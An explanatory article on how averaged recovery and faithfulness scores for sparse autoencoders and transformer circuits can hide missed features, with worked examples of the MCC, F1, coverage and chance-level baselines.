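# How average scores hide what interpretability methods miss

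## What recovery and faithfulness scores measure, and what an average leaves out

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine the numbers inside a neural network to learn how it computes its outputs. In a language model, these numbers are called activations, and the model has a list of several hundred or several thousand of them at every layer for every token (a word or piece of a word). Sparse autoencoders split activations into parts that a person may be able to recognise. Circuit analysis looks for the small portion of the model that does a particular job. Researchers grade both kinds of method with numerical scores and usually publish an average over many features or prompts.

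### Features and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally, such as the text being in French or the subject of the sentence being plural. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats each feature as a direction in activation space. The activation values form an arrow in a space with one dimension per value. The more strongly a feature is present, the further the arrow reaches along that feature's direction, and when several features are present, their contributions add up. This is a hypothesis about how networks store information, supported partly by the fact that arithmetic on word representations often works. For example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen".

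A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 feature directions if they must all be at right angles to one another. Many more fit if they only have to be nearly at right angles, and the possible number grows exponentially with the dimension. The features then interfere with one another, because a feature that is present looks like a faint trace of others. Elhage and colleagues showed this trade-off in a small network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features occurred often, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 90% of inputs, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon have a cosine similarity of about 0.31 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle), so one feature at full strength looks like each neighbour at nearly a third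 of full strength. This interference does little harm as long as the features seldom occur together.

This packing, called superposition, explains why single neurons in a language model tend to respond to several unrelated things, and why the number of neurons is a poor guide to the number of features. In 2023, Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* reported splitting a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features.

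### What a sparse autoencoder does

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on a large store of activations in order to undo the packing. An encoder reads one activation and assigns a strength to each latent, a learned unit with its own direction. Nearly all of these strengths are zero. A decoder then multiplies each latent's direction by its strength and adds up the results. In the version of Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, training minimises

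squared reconstruction error + α × (sum of latent strengths),

where α sets how much accuracy the SAE gives up in exchange for using few latents. Other designs simply cap the number of latents that may fire at once. The full set of learned directions is the dictionary, and Cunningham and colleagues state the goal in demanding terms: for any feature of the network, the dictionary should contain a direction that approximately matches it.

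Reconstruction is easy to check, usually by measuring explained variance, the share of the variance in the activations that the SAE's output accounts for. It equals 0 when the SAE does no better than always guessing the mean activation, and 1 when it reproduces every activation exactly. But the goal is to recover features, and an SAE can reconstruct activations well using the wrong directions. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) therefore insist on treating reconstruction and recovery as separate outcomes in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies.

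Recovery is hard to measure because nobody has a list of a language model's true features. Chanin (2026) explains in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that researchers instead rank SAEs on proxy scores, such as how well a few latents can predict which language a text is written in.

The way around this is to build artificial activations from features the experimenter has chosen. Conjecture's *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* did so in 2022 with a toy dataset. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran a harder version in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the true features. For each artificial activation, they switched on about 20 of these at random, gave each a random strength and added them up. They trained each SAE on the sums alone. Then, for each true feature, they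 computed the best-match cosine, which is the highest cosine similarity between that feature's direction and any latent's direction. On one variant of these data, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used more realistic synthetic data in *SynthSAEBench*, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together, and some can occur only when a broader one does, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". To score recovery, they pair latents with true features one to one and report the mean cosine similarity of the pairs.

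Every feature in a synthetic test is a direction by construction, but real models may store some information in other shapes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept this weakness and treat their benchmark as a lower bound, because an SAE that fails when its own assumptions hold exactly is unlikely to work on a real model. That argument seems right, but a good synthetic score doesn't guarantee a good dictionary on real activations.

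### Circuits, ablation and faithfulness

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that, according to the researchers who propose it, carries out a given task. The best-studied example concerns indirect object identification (IOI), a task that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced. The model reads a sentence such as

"When Anna and Peter arrived at the park, Peter handed a ball to"

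and should continue with "Anna", the name that does not repeat. Wang and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. They measured its performance by the logit difference: the raw score that the model gives to the right name minus the score it gives to the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences the mean difference was 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. They attributed most of this to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the components that move information from one position in the text to another.

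Testing such a claim means running the circuit without the rest of the model. Later components still need input from the parts left out, so experimenters ablate those parts, replacing their activations with uninformative values. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compares the common choices. Zero ablation inserts zeros, which may be far from anything the component normally produces. Mean ablation inserts the component's average activation over a set of prompts, and resample ablation inserts its activation on one other prompt. Wang and colleagues used means over sentences containing three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name repeats but keeps whatever the sentences have in common, including that a name should come next. Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly determines what the task is.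 A circuit that still performs the task under mean ablation may leave out the components that determine that a name comes next, whereas zero ablation would force the researcher to include them.

Faithfulness is how closely the circuit, with everything else ablated, reproduces the full model's behaviour. Wang and colleagues compared the mean logit differences directly. Their circuit fell 0.46 short of the model's 3.56, which they described as 87% of the model's performance. A plain percentage of this kind can flatter a circuit, because a model with every component ablated may still score above zero. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, therefore subtract the score of this "empty circuit" from both sides:

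faithfulness = (circuit score − empty-circuit score) / (full-model score − empty-circuit score)

They reason that, under mean ablation, the empty circuit represents what the model would do if it knew the task but nothing about the particular input. Suppose the full model scores 4.0, the circuit 3.1 and the empty circuit 1.0. The plain ratio is 3.1 / 4.0, or 78%. The normalised score subtracts the empty circuit's 1.0 from both numbers, which gives 2.1 / 3.0, or 70%. An empty circuit therefore gets 0% instead of the 25% it would get under the plain ratio. The normalised score can also fall below 0% if the circuit does worse than the empty one, or exceed 100% if it does better than the full model.

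*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, adopted the same formula, as did *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Arora and colleagues average each score over the test prompts before dividing. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) instead defines faithfulness as the distance between the circuit's output and the model's, but also averages over a dataset. A faithfulness of 0.9 therefore describes a set of prompts as a whole. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit matches GPT-2 small on average but not on many individual prompts.

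A faithful circuit can also be incomplete. Wang and colleagues imagine a model that runs two identical circuits, each able to produce the answer alone. A researcher who finds one of them will measure perfect faithfulness and miss half of the mechanism. A complete circuit contains everything the model uses for the task, including components that act only when others are removed. In a real model, Wang and colleagues ablated all the heads that copy the right name to the output, and the logit difference dropped by only 5% because other heads took over the copying.

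A simple check is to reverse the test by ablating the circuit, keeping the rest of the model, and applying the same formula. Arora and colleagues call the result the completeness score. A perfect circuit scores 0, because nothing outside it should be able to do the task.

### Two dictionaries with the same average

Suppose an experimenter compares two SAEs on ten known features. The first, the even dictionary, matches every feature with a best-match cosine of 0.6. The second, the split dictionary, matches five features perfectly, at 1.0, and the other five at 0.2. Coverage is the share of features whose score reaches a stated threshold.

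| | Even dictionary | Split dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Best-match cosines | ten at 0.6 | five at 1.0, five at 0.2 |
| Mean | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Coverage at a threshold of 0.8 | 0% | 50% |
| Coverage at a threshold of 0.5 | 100% | 50% |
| Lowest score | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The even and split dictionaries have the same mean, but they are very different to work with. In the even dictionary, every latent has a cosine of 0.6, an angle of about 53 degrees, so it points well away from the feature it is supposed to represent. The split dictionary has five latents that someone could use with confidence and almost nothing for the other five features.

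Coverage has its own problem, which is that the ranking can depend on the threshold. In the two threshold rows, the split dictionary looks better at 0.8 and the even one looks better at 0.5, so whoever chooses the threshold can choose which dictionary looks better. Coverage can also change sharply when a feature's score barely moves. If one feature out of ten moves from 0.79 to 0.81, coverage at 0.8 rises by ten percentage points while the mean rises by 0.002.

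The same arithmetic applies to a circuit, with ten prompts in place of ten features. A circuit with a faithfulness of 0.6 may recover 60% of the effect on every prompt, or all of it on half the prompts and very little on the rest.

### When the difference matters

This difference matters to someone looking for one particular feature, such as an auditor who wants to know whether a model internally marks certain requests as dangerous. If the feature is equally likely to fall in either half of the split dictionary, the auditor has a 50% chance of finding a clean latent there, while the even dictionary has none to find. The auditor can't tell from a mean of 0.6 which situation applies, so the score is little help in interpreting a search that finds nothing. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that a failed search has several possible explanations anyway, including the training data and the way the SAE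 encodes its inputs.

Editing a model also depends on finding particular features. Marks and colleagues took a profession classifier that had learned to rely on gender and removed the SAE features that a human judged irrelevant to the task. Accuracy on balanced data rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and the lowest accuracy among the four groups (male and female nurses and professors) rose from 24.4% to 76.0%. The method can only remove features the dictionary has found, so if the gender features had been in the missing half of a split dictionary, they would have stayed in the classifier even if the mean score was respectable.

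Claims of completeness are the most vulnerable to omissions that an average hides. Cunningham and colleagues mention the goal of "enumerative safety", in which a complete list of a model's features would support a guarantee against dangerous behaviour. An incomplete list cannot support that guarantee, even if everything on it is accurate. Similarly, a claim that a circuit is the whole mechanism for a task is false if the circuit leaves out a backup component or a different route that the model uses for some prompts.

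Some uses don't need this distinction. To compare circuit-finding methods across a fixed set of tasks, Mueller and colleagues average faithfulness over prompts and combine the results for circuits of many sizes. An average also suits someone choosing a default method for typical inputs, if they count equal errors on different prompts equally. The mean uses the exact value of every score, so it is steadier than coverage when the test set is small. But it cannot support a later claim about a single feature or a claim that there are no gaps.

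Anyone who runs or judges such an evaluation has to settle the following questions, best taken in this order:

1. What is the score averaged over, and how much does each item count?
2. How are the scores spread across features, and what would random directions have scored?
3. Does recovery get worse for features that seldom occur?
4. Does the circuit reproduce the model on single prompts, or only in the mean?
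5. How low does the score go when someone searches for the inputs, or the removals, that do the most damage?
6. Do results differ where the model answers wrongly, where the wording changes, or where the model uses another mechanism?
7. What can anyone say about coverage in a real model, whose true features are unknown?
8. Is the gap between two methods larger than the noise, and which numbers should the write-up contain?

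## Choosing what the score is averaged over

The choice of what to average over determines which failures affect the score. On synthetic data, researchers can average a recovery score over the true features or over the SAE's latents. An SAE often has far fewer latents than there are features. An average over latents leaves out any feature without a latent of its own, so missing that feature does not lower the score.

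### Three averages of the same cosines

A case with two true features, A and B, and two latents, X and Y, is enough to separate the common measures. Their cosine similarities are:

| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Latent X | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Latent Y | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The mean over features takes each feature's best-match cosine. For N true features and L latents,

feature-side mean = (1/N) × sum over features of (highest cosine with any latent).

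A's best match is X at 0.9 and B's best match is also X, at 0.8, so the mean is 0.85. The mean over latents turns this around:

latent-side mean = (1/L) × sum over latents of (highest cosine with any feature).

X scores 0.9 and Y scores 0.7, both against A, and the mean is 0.80.

The best-match measure comes from Conjecture's toy-data report and is usually called "mean max cosine similarity", or MMCS. The name doesn't specify which of the two sets of vectors being compared the mean is taken over. It is also used for a different measurement. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) applies it to the latents of a single SAE, measuring how close each one is to its nearest neighbour. A high value there suggests that the SAE has split features into near-duplicates rather than recovered them well.

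The third measure is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow from independent component analysis, a family of methods for separating mixed signals. It allows each latent to count for only one feature:

MCC = (1/min(L, N)) × (highest total of absolute cosines over all one-to-one pairings).

The absolute value means that a latent pointing exactly backwards still counts as a match. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard procedure for assignment problems, finds the pairing with the highest total. In the example, pairing X with A and Y with B gives 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0. Pairing X with B and Y with A gives 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5, so the algorithm returns the second pairing, and the MCC is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75.

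The feature-side mean was the highest of the three because X was the best match for both features. Deleting Y would leave it at 0.85. At a larger scale, this sharing can give a bad dictionary a decent score. Suppose there are 1,000 mutually orthogonal features and an SAE with 1,000 latents. The features are split into 500 pairs, with one latent exactly midway between the two features in each pair, and the other 500 latents are orthogonal to every feature. Each feature then has a best-match cosine of 0.71, and so the average is also 0.71, although no latent points at any feature. One-to-one pairing exposes the problem because only 500 features can be matched to a midway latent. The others get 0, and the MCC is 0.35.

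But deleting the 500 useless latents doubles the SAE's MCC to 0.71, even though the SAE captures the features no better or worse than before. The score is averaged over the smaller of the latent and feature counts, which falls from 1,000 to 500, so the unpaired features no longer lower the average. Pairing prevents sharing from inflating the score only if the average includes unpaired features.

Thresholds give some protection against several features sharing a latent, though less than one might expect. Korznikov and colleagues count a feature as recovered when its best-match cosine exceeds 0.8, and they allow sharing. A latent midway between two features reaches 0.8 with both if the features have a cosine of 0.28 with each other. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, a typical direction has about seven neighbours at least that close. Sharing can only raise the count, so the low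 recovery they report for most designs would be no higher if each feature had to be paired with its own latent.

Recovery percentages from different experiments therefore shouldn't be compared directly. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents Korznikov and colleagues' counts alongside MCC scores from SynthSAEBench, but warns that the data, SAE designs and matching rules all differ. When all features occurred equally often, one design recovered 99.9% of them by the unpaired count, while the Matryoshka design recovered 0.03% (one feature out of 3,200). The same Matryoshka design ranks first in SynthSAEBench.

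### Scoring when a latent fires

Cosines compare directions only. A latent can point the right way and still fire at the wrong times, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also treat each latent as a yes-or-no detector for the feature it matches best. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is really present. Recall is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires. F1 combines them:

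F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If a latent fires on 100 activations, 80 of which contain the feature, and the feature occurs 160 times in all, precision is 0.8, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.62. The benchmark's score is the mean over latents.

This procedure allows several latents to match the same feature. An SAE whose 4,096 latents were all copies of one perfect latent would have a mean F1 of 1.0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore add feature uniqueness, which is the number of different features that are the best match for at least one latent, divided by the number of latents. The SAE full of copies would have a uniqueness of 1/4,096. In the two-latent example, X and Y both match A best, so uniqueness is 0.5.

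Uniqueness does not measure quality by itself, because every latent has a best match, however poor. If 4,096 latents pointed in random directions, their best matches among 16,384 features would still include roughly 3,600 different features, giving a uniqueness of about 0.88. Uniqueness is useful mainly as a check on a high F1.

### A perfect score with three quarters missing

SynthSAEBench has 16,384 true features, and its makers recommend testing SAEs with 4,096 latents. For his audit of SAE benchmarks, Chanin built an oracle at this width to serve as a control. Its decoder holds the first 4,096 true directions, and its encoder returns the exact strength of each of those features. The arithmetic is short:

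- MCC = 4,096 × 1.0 / min(4,096, 16,384) = 1.0
- mean F1 = 1.0
- uniqueness = 4,096 / 4,096 = 1.0
- coverage = 4,096 / 16,384 = 25%

All three latent-side scores are perfect, and 12,288 features are missing. A feature-side mean would show the gap, though in a blurred form. Because of superposition, the average feature in the benchmark has a cosine of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour. The oracle's missing features therefore score up to about 0.15 each without any latent of their own, and its feature-side mean is at most 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.15, or 0.36. (The missing features are also the rarest ones, so they account for less than three quarters of what happens in the data.)

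Readers do make this mistake. In *letting claude do autonomous research to improve saes* (2026), one of the benchmark's makers described how an AI agent raised the best mean F1 from 0.88 to 0.97. A commenter took this to mean that each feature in the activations had a latent that fired exactly when it should, and asked whether the SAEs had 16,000 latents. The author replied that they had 4,096.

### What the benchmark found

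Each artificial activation in SynthSAEBench contains an average of 34 features. Firing probabilities range from 0.05% for the rarest feature to 40% for the most common. About two thirds of the features belong to 128 family trees of broader and narrower features, and siblings never occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs on 200 million activations, varied the average number of active latents from 15 to 45, and repeated each setting with five random seeds.

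Matryoshka SAEs had the best F1 and MCC, with mean F1 peaking at about 0.88 and MCC at about 0.78, but their explained variance was poor. They require nested portions of the dictionary, such as the first 128 latents and the first 512, to reconstruct the activation on their own, which encourages the early latents to learn common, general features. Matching-pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract what each one explains before choosing the next, had the highest explained variance but poor F1 and MCC.

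To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied how much the feature directions overlap by changing the number of dimensions. As the overlap grew, matching pursuit's explained variance rose while its F1 and MCC fell. Explained variance fell for the other designs. Choosing latents in sequence probably lets the SAE use accidental overlaps between directions to rebuild an activation from the wrong parts. Someone who selected an SAE by reconstruction alone would have picked the design with some of the worst latents.

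Including the unpaired features in the average as zeros would not have changed the ranking by MCC. All the SAEs have 4,096 latents, so every MCC would be divided by four, and the Matryoshka score would fall from 0.78 to about 0.20.

The comparison with supervised probes is harder to interpret, because the two averages cover different things. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used the true labels to train a logistic regression classifier for each of the 4,096 most frequent features, and obtained a mean F1 of 0.974. They treat the gap between this and the SAE's 0.88 as a real limitation of current SAEs. But the probes' average covers a list of features fixed in advance, while the SAE's average scores each latent on whichever feature it matches best, so a frequent feature that no latent matches doesn't lower the SAE's average. Scoring both on the fixed list would probably widen the gap. The probes also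 had two advantages. They were trained on the true labels, and each had a firing threshold tuned to maximise F1, whereas a latent counts as firing whenever its strength is above zero.

F1 and MCC also diverge. Allowing more latents to be active raises recall but lowers precision. Chanin found that on most designs, F1 falls once the number of active latents passes some optimum, while MCC stays high. The agent-improved SAE had a mean F1 of 0.97 but an MCC of only 0.84. Its author suspected that the SAE's width was limiting MCC, and tested this by training a 4,096-latent decoder on the true feature strengths. Even with these strengths standing in for a perfect encoder's output, the decoder's MCC was only about 0.87.

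The oracle scores 1.0 because nobody trained it to reconstruct anything. A trained decoder can lower its error by shifting the directions it has towards features it lacks. If "dog" has a latent and the individual breeds do not, adding a little of the average breed to the "dog" direction improves the reconstruction. Missing features can therefore lower MCC slightly by distorting the features that are present, even though the denominator doesn't include the missing ones. They affect F1 much less, since a latent whose direction has shifted slightly may still fire at the right times.

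### The case for leaving the misses out

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose narrow SAEs deliberately. They think a language model always has more features than any SAE trained on it has latents, so a synthetic test should have the same shortage. A score averaged over all features would then mostly reflect features the SAE had no room for, and reveal little about the ones it learned. For example, Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 80 latents on data built from 800 features and measured an MCC of 0.75. Even a flawless SAE of that size could give only 10% of the features their own latent. The MCC shows that the 80 learned directions were well off target, which would have been hard to see from a coverage figure below 10%.

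There is also a theoretical argument that a narrow SAE's latents should be real features rather than arbitrary blends. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove what they call the recovery principle, which states that, under certain assumptions, an undersized dictionary recovers the most prevalent features and a larger one recovers those plus the next most prevalent. If this holds, a latent-side score measures how well the SAE has learned the most prevalent features. The theorem assumes that the dictionary has a suitable sparsity and a reconstruction error close to the best possible, and that any two features sometimes occur apart. A second theorem adapts the result to parent and child features. As indirect support, Peng and colleagues report that about 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents reappear in every larger SAE they trained.

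SynthSAEBench supports the principle only in part. MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79 across Chanin's panel of 35 SAEs, whose sparsity levels ran from below the true level to above it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute such shortfalls to latents that mix several features. They argue that designers should find ways to avoid this mixing even when the SAE is too narrow, so narrowness would not excuse a low score.

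The defence is convincing only for comparing SAEs of equal width. For example, if two SAEs were trained on the benchmark, one with 1,024 latents and an MCC of 0.95 would rank above one with 8,192 latents and an MCC of 0.80. Counting unpaired features as zeros means multiplying each MCC by the SAE's number of latents and dividing by the benchmark's 16,384 features, which gives 0.06 for the small SAE and 0.40 for the large one. The large SAE now scores higher because it has learned far more of the features, though the small one has cleaner latents.

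When the SAE has more latents than there are features, dividing by the smaller count omits latents instead of features. Song and colleagues measured an MCC of 0.95 for 160 latents and 80 features. Every feature is matched to a latent, which leaves 80 latents unmatched. These could be duplicates or noise without affecting the score, whereas a mean over latents would include them.

### Which features belong in the count

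Some features should be left out of the average. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a toy model that compresses 32 features into eight dimensions, representing 22 of them well and dropping the other ten. Its recovery score is the share of the 22 whose best match has an absolute cosine of at least 0.90. One SAE design scored 100% in all three runs, while the best setting of another scored 77%. If the dropped features counted as missed, the scores over all 32 would be at most 69% and 53%.

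The smaller denominator is right in this case because an SAE can't recover what the model has discarded. But in SynthSAEBench, the remaining 12,288 features are all present in the activations, and the SAE failed to learn latents for them. A feature should be excluded from the average only if the model doesn't represent it, so these features should be counted.

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) studies models trained on transcripts of chess and Othello games, where the experimenter knows the state of the board at each move. For each property of the board, such as a particular piece on a particular square, the researchers find the latent with the highest F1, then average these scores over all properties. They call this average "coverage", although it is a mean and not the share of properties above a threshold.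 As *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) explains, coverage reaches 1 only if every property has a latent that classifies it perfectly, so a property without a good latent lowers the score. With a trained model, a supervised probe can help decide which properties to include.

The superposition survey by Shi and colleagues reports that the best chess SAEs scored 0.48 on this measure, while linear probes scored 0.98. The model clearly held the information, so most of the shortfall is due to the SAEs. For chess strategy, low SAE scores are harder to interpret. The probes fell below an F1 of 0.95 on six of 15 strategic concepts, and the SAEs did worst on those same concepts, so their low scores may partly reflect a model that never represented the concepts clearly.

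In the same SAE research, the best chess SAEs scored much higher, at 0.85, on board reconstruction, which predicts the board from all latents that reliably indicate a property. *From States to Dynamics* (2026), which applies both measures to an Othello model, warns against reading them as two ways of averaging one result. The 0.48 gives each property equal weight and allows only one latent for each. Board reconstruction uses the whole labelled dictionary and pools its hits and errors over all squares into one F1. Several latents that each detect a piece in only some positions can score well together even if each scores poorly alone.

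### Matching the denominator to the question

What to average over depends on the SAE's purpose. An auditor looking for a particular feature needs a score averaged over features, while someone trying to interpret latents needs one averaged over latents. MCC suits a designer comparing training methods at a fixed width.

| Question | What to average over | What to report beside it |
|---|---|---|
| How much of what the model represents has the SAE learned? | All represented features, paired one to one, with unpaired features as 0 | Coverage at a stated threshold |
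| Is there a usable latent for a given feature? | All represented features, each with its best latent by F1 | How many features share a latent |
| Does a latent chosen at random correspond to a feature? | All latents, including those that hardly ever fire | Uniqueness |
| Which design learns cleaner directions at the same width? | One-to-one pairs, as in MCC | The number of latents and the number of features |

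## Plotting per-feature scores and telling recovery from chance

Someone who has settled which features belong in the count should look at their separate scores before averaging them. The procedure has five steps:

1. Compute one score for each feature, such as its best-match cosine.
2. Draw a histogram of the scores, with bins narrow enough to separate two peaks.
3. Draw the coverage curve, which gives the share of features that reach each threshold from 0 to 1.
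4. Mark on both plots the score that random directions would get.
5. Choose one or more thresholds, with a reason for each, and read the coverage off the curve.

Setting the thresholds is the last step because they have to lie well above the chance level, and the histogram may have a gap where their exact values hardly matter. Anyone comparing two methods should still set them on separate data before the comparison, because the choice can determine which method looks better, as it did for the even and split dictionaries.

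### The mean as an area

For scores between 0 and 1, the mean is the area under the coverage curve:

mean score = ∫ coverage(t) dt, with t running from 0 to 1.

To see why, take one feature out of N with a score of 0.6. It counts towards coverage at every threshold up to 0.6 and at none above it, so it adds a strip of height 1/N and length 0.6 to the area. The strips of all N features add up to the sum of the scores divided by N. (A best-match cosine can be negative in principle, but with hundreds of latents at least one nearly always points to the feature's side.)

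The even dictionary's curve stays at 100% up to a threshold of 0.6 and then drops to zero, which gives an area of 0.6. The split dictionary's curve drops to 50% just above 0.2 and stays there up to 1.0, which gives an area of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, also 0.6. The mean equals this area, so it is the same for both dictionaries even though their curves have different shapes. The median and the 10th percentile can also be read off the curve, as the thresholds at which coverage passes 50% and 90%. If one method's curve lies above another's everywhere, that method has higher coverage at every threshold and a higher mean. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on the threshold.

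The curve does not identify which features score badly, and it changes with which items are included. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) plots the share of latents that have a close match in every other training run, for thresholds from 0.6 to 0.9. SAEs trained with a standard sparsity penalty scored higher than the paper's new method in three of four comparisons, but the new method scored higher among the 0.05% of latents with the highest peak activations.

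### What random directions score

A best-match cosine is the highest of many cosines, so it is well above zero even when the SAE has learned nothing. The chance level follows from the distribution of the angle between two random directions, which Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, give exactly. In d dimensions, the density of the angle θ is proportional to (sin θ)^(d−2). Rewritten for the cosine x, the density becomes

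f(x) = Γ(d/2) / (√π · Γ((d−1)/2)) × (1 − x²)^((d−3)/2),

where Γ is the gamma function, which here only makes the total probability equal 1. Let F(x) be the probability that a single random cosine is at most x. The best of M independent cosines is at most x only if all M of them are, so

P(best-match cosine ≤ x) = F(x)^M.

Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic test has d = 100 and M = 3,200. The median chance score is the x for which F(x)^3,200 = 0.5. A single random latent exceeds this x about once in 4,600 tries, which puts x at 0.344. The mean is slightly higher, at about 0.35. About 98% of chance scores fall between 0.29 and 0.43, and the highest of 3,200 would typically be only about 0.5.

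Suppose an SAE in this setting finds 8% of the features with a cosine of 0.95 and leaves the other 92% at the chance level of 0.35. Its mean is 0.08 × 0.95 + 0.92 × 0.35, or about 0.40. A reader could mistake that for 40% recovery, although random directions would score 0.35. We can subtract the chance level from the mean and divide by the difference between a perfect score of 1 and chance, as the normalised faithfulness score does with the empty circuit as its baseline. This gives 0.05 / 0.65, or roughly 0.08, which is fairer, but an SAE with every feature at 0.40 would get the same score.

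The chance level varies a good deal between experiments:

| Dimensions | Latents | Median chance score |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 2,048 | 0.47 |
| 64 | 256 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 3,200 | 0.34 |
| 128 | 8,192 | 0.33 |
| 768 | 16,384 | 0.14 |

The number of dimensions affects the chance score far more than the number of latents does. Doubling the latents in 100 dimensions raises the median chance score only from 0.34 to 0.36. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses absolute cosines, which have the same effect as doubling the latents because each latent gets two chances to match. A best-match cosine of 0.4 therefore means little in a 100-dimensional toy test but is clearly above chance in a model with 768 dimensions. The chance level for MCC has no equally simple formula because each latent can match only one feature, so it has to come from a simulation with random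 dictionaries.

The formula assumes that directions are spread evenly over the whole space, but learned directions usually aren't. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs with different random seeds on the same GPT-2 activations. Latents that hardly ever reappeared in other runs had an effective dimension of 59–65% of the space, compared with about 80% for latents that nearly always reappeared. If all 16,384 latents were random directions within 60% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the median chance score would be 0.18 instead of 0.14. In the 100-dimensional test, the same restriction would raise it from 0.34 to 0.44.

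A stricter baseline for real activations therefore uses random directions drawn from a normal distribution with the activations' own covariance, so that the directions are concentrated in the same parts of the space as the activations. Korznikov and colleagues used such directions to initialise some of their control SAEs. Evaluators who report scores only slightly above the simple chance level should use this baseline, which takes little extra work.

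### Two peaks in language-model dictionaries

A histogram with one peak at the chance level and another near 1 suggests that the SAE has found some features and missed the rest. An early experiment on a language model produced such a histogram in 2023. Researchers trained six SAEs, with 256 to 8,192 latents, on a 128-dimensional layer of a very small model. The true features were unknown, so they scored each latent in one SAE by its highest cosine similarity with any latent in a larger one. When they compared the 1,024-latent SAE with the 8,192-latent one, the scores peaked near 0.3 and near 1.

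The formula gives a chance score of 0.33 here, close to the lower peak. To check the match directly, the researchers compared all scores below 0.5 with scores from random vectors. They used the earth mover's distance, which measures how much of one histogram has to move, and how far, to turn it into the other. The distance between the learned scores and a random sample was less than twice the distance between random samples. Most latents that scored near chance against one larger dictionary also scored near chance against a second.

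The share of latents with high scores fell from over 90% in the 256-latent dictionary to under 25% in the 4,096-latent one. The number of high-scoring latents still rose, because the dictionary was sixteen times larger. The average score across latents would therefore have fallen sharply, even though the larger SAE learned a greater number of reproducible directions.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found the same two groups in a larger model. They trained two SAEs of 32,768 latents that differed only in random seed, then paired the latents one to one. Only 42% had a partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both encoder and decoder directions. Peng and colleagues report that size again mattered, with matches across seeds falling from 91.8% at 512 latents to 87.0% at 4,096 and 54.5% at 32,768, although the largest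 SAEs also had twice as many active latents.

A latent that scores at chance in these comparisons has no counterpart in the other dictionary, but it isn't necessarily noise. Many of Paulo and Belrose's unmatched latents had explanations that predicted well when the latents would fire. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest another reason for low scores, which they tested on synthetic data with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features pointed in generic directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. The generic features reappeared in nearly every training run and closely matched the true directions. The 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because each run divided the plane differently. An SAE can therefore find the right region of activation space and still get a low cosine similarity for every feature in it.

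The GPT-2 results from the same paper also look split, with 52% of latents reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs and 10% in at most 5%. Part of that split could come from the scoring, which counts a latent as reappearing if its best cosine reaches 0.7. A latent that always scores 0.72 therefore gets 100%, while one that always scores 0.68 gets 0%. A histogram of the cosines would avoid this. The control experiment is more convincing, because the stable group collapsed over a wide range of thresholds when Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights.

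### When most features are half-matched

Coverage can also be low when features don't divide clearly into found and missed. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) built artificial activations from 256 known features in 64 dimensions. Some features came in parent and child pairs, where the child could occur only with its parent. Lionel Levine had proposed the experiment in a research agenda to find out when SAEs recover the features and when they merge the pairs. Plascencia ran 200 fits, using 20 random starts for each of ten combinations of nesting, sparsity penalty and dictionary size.

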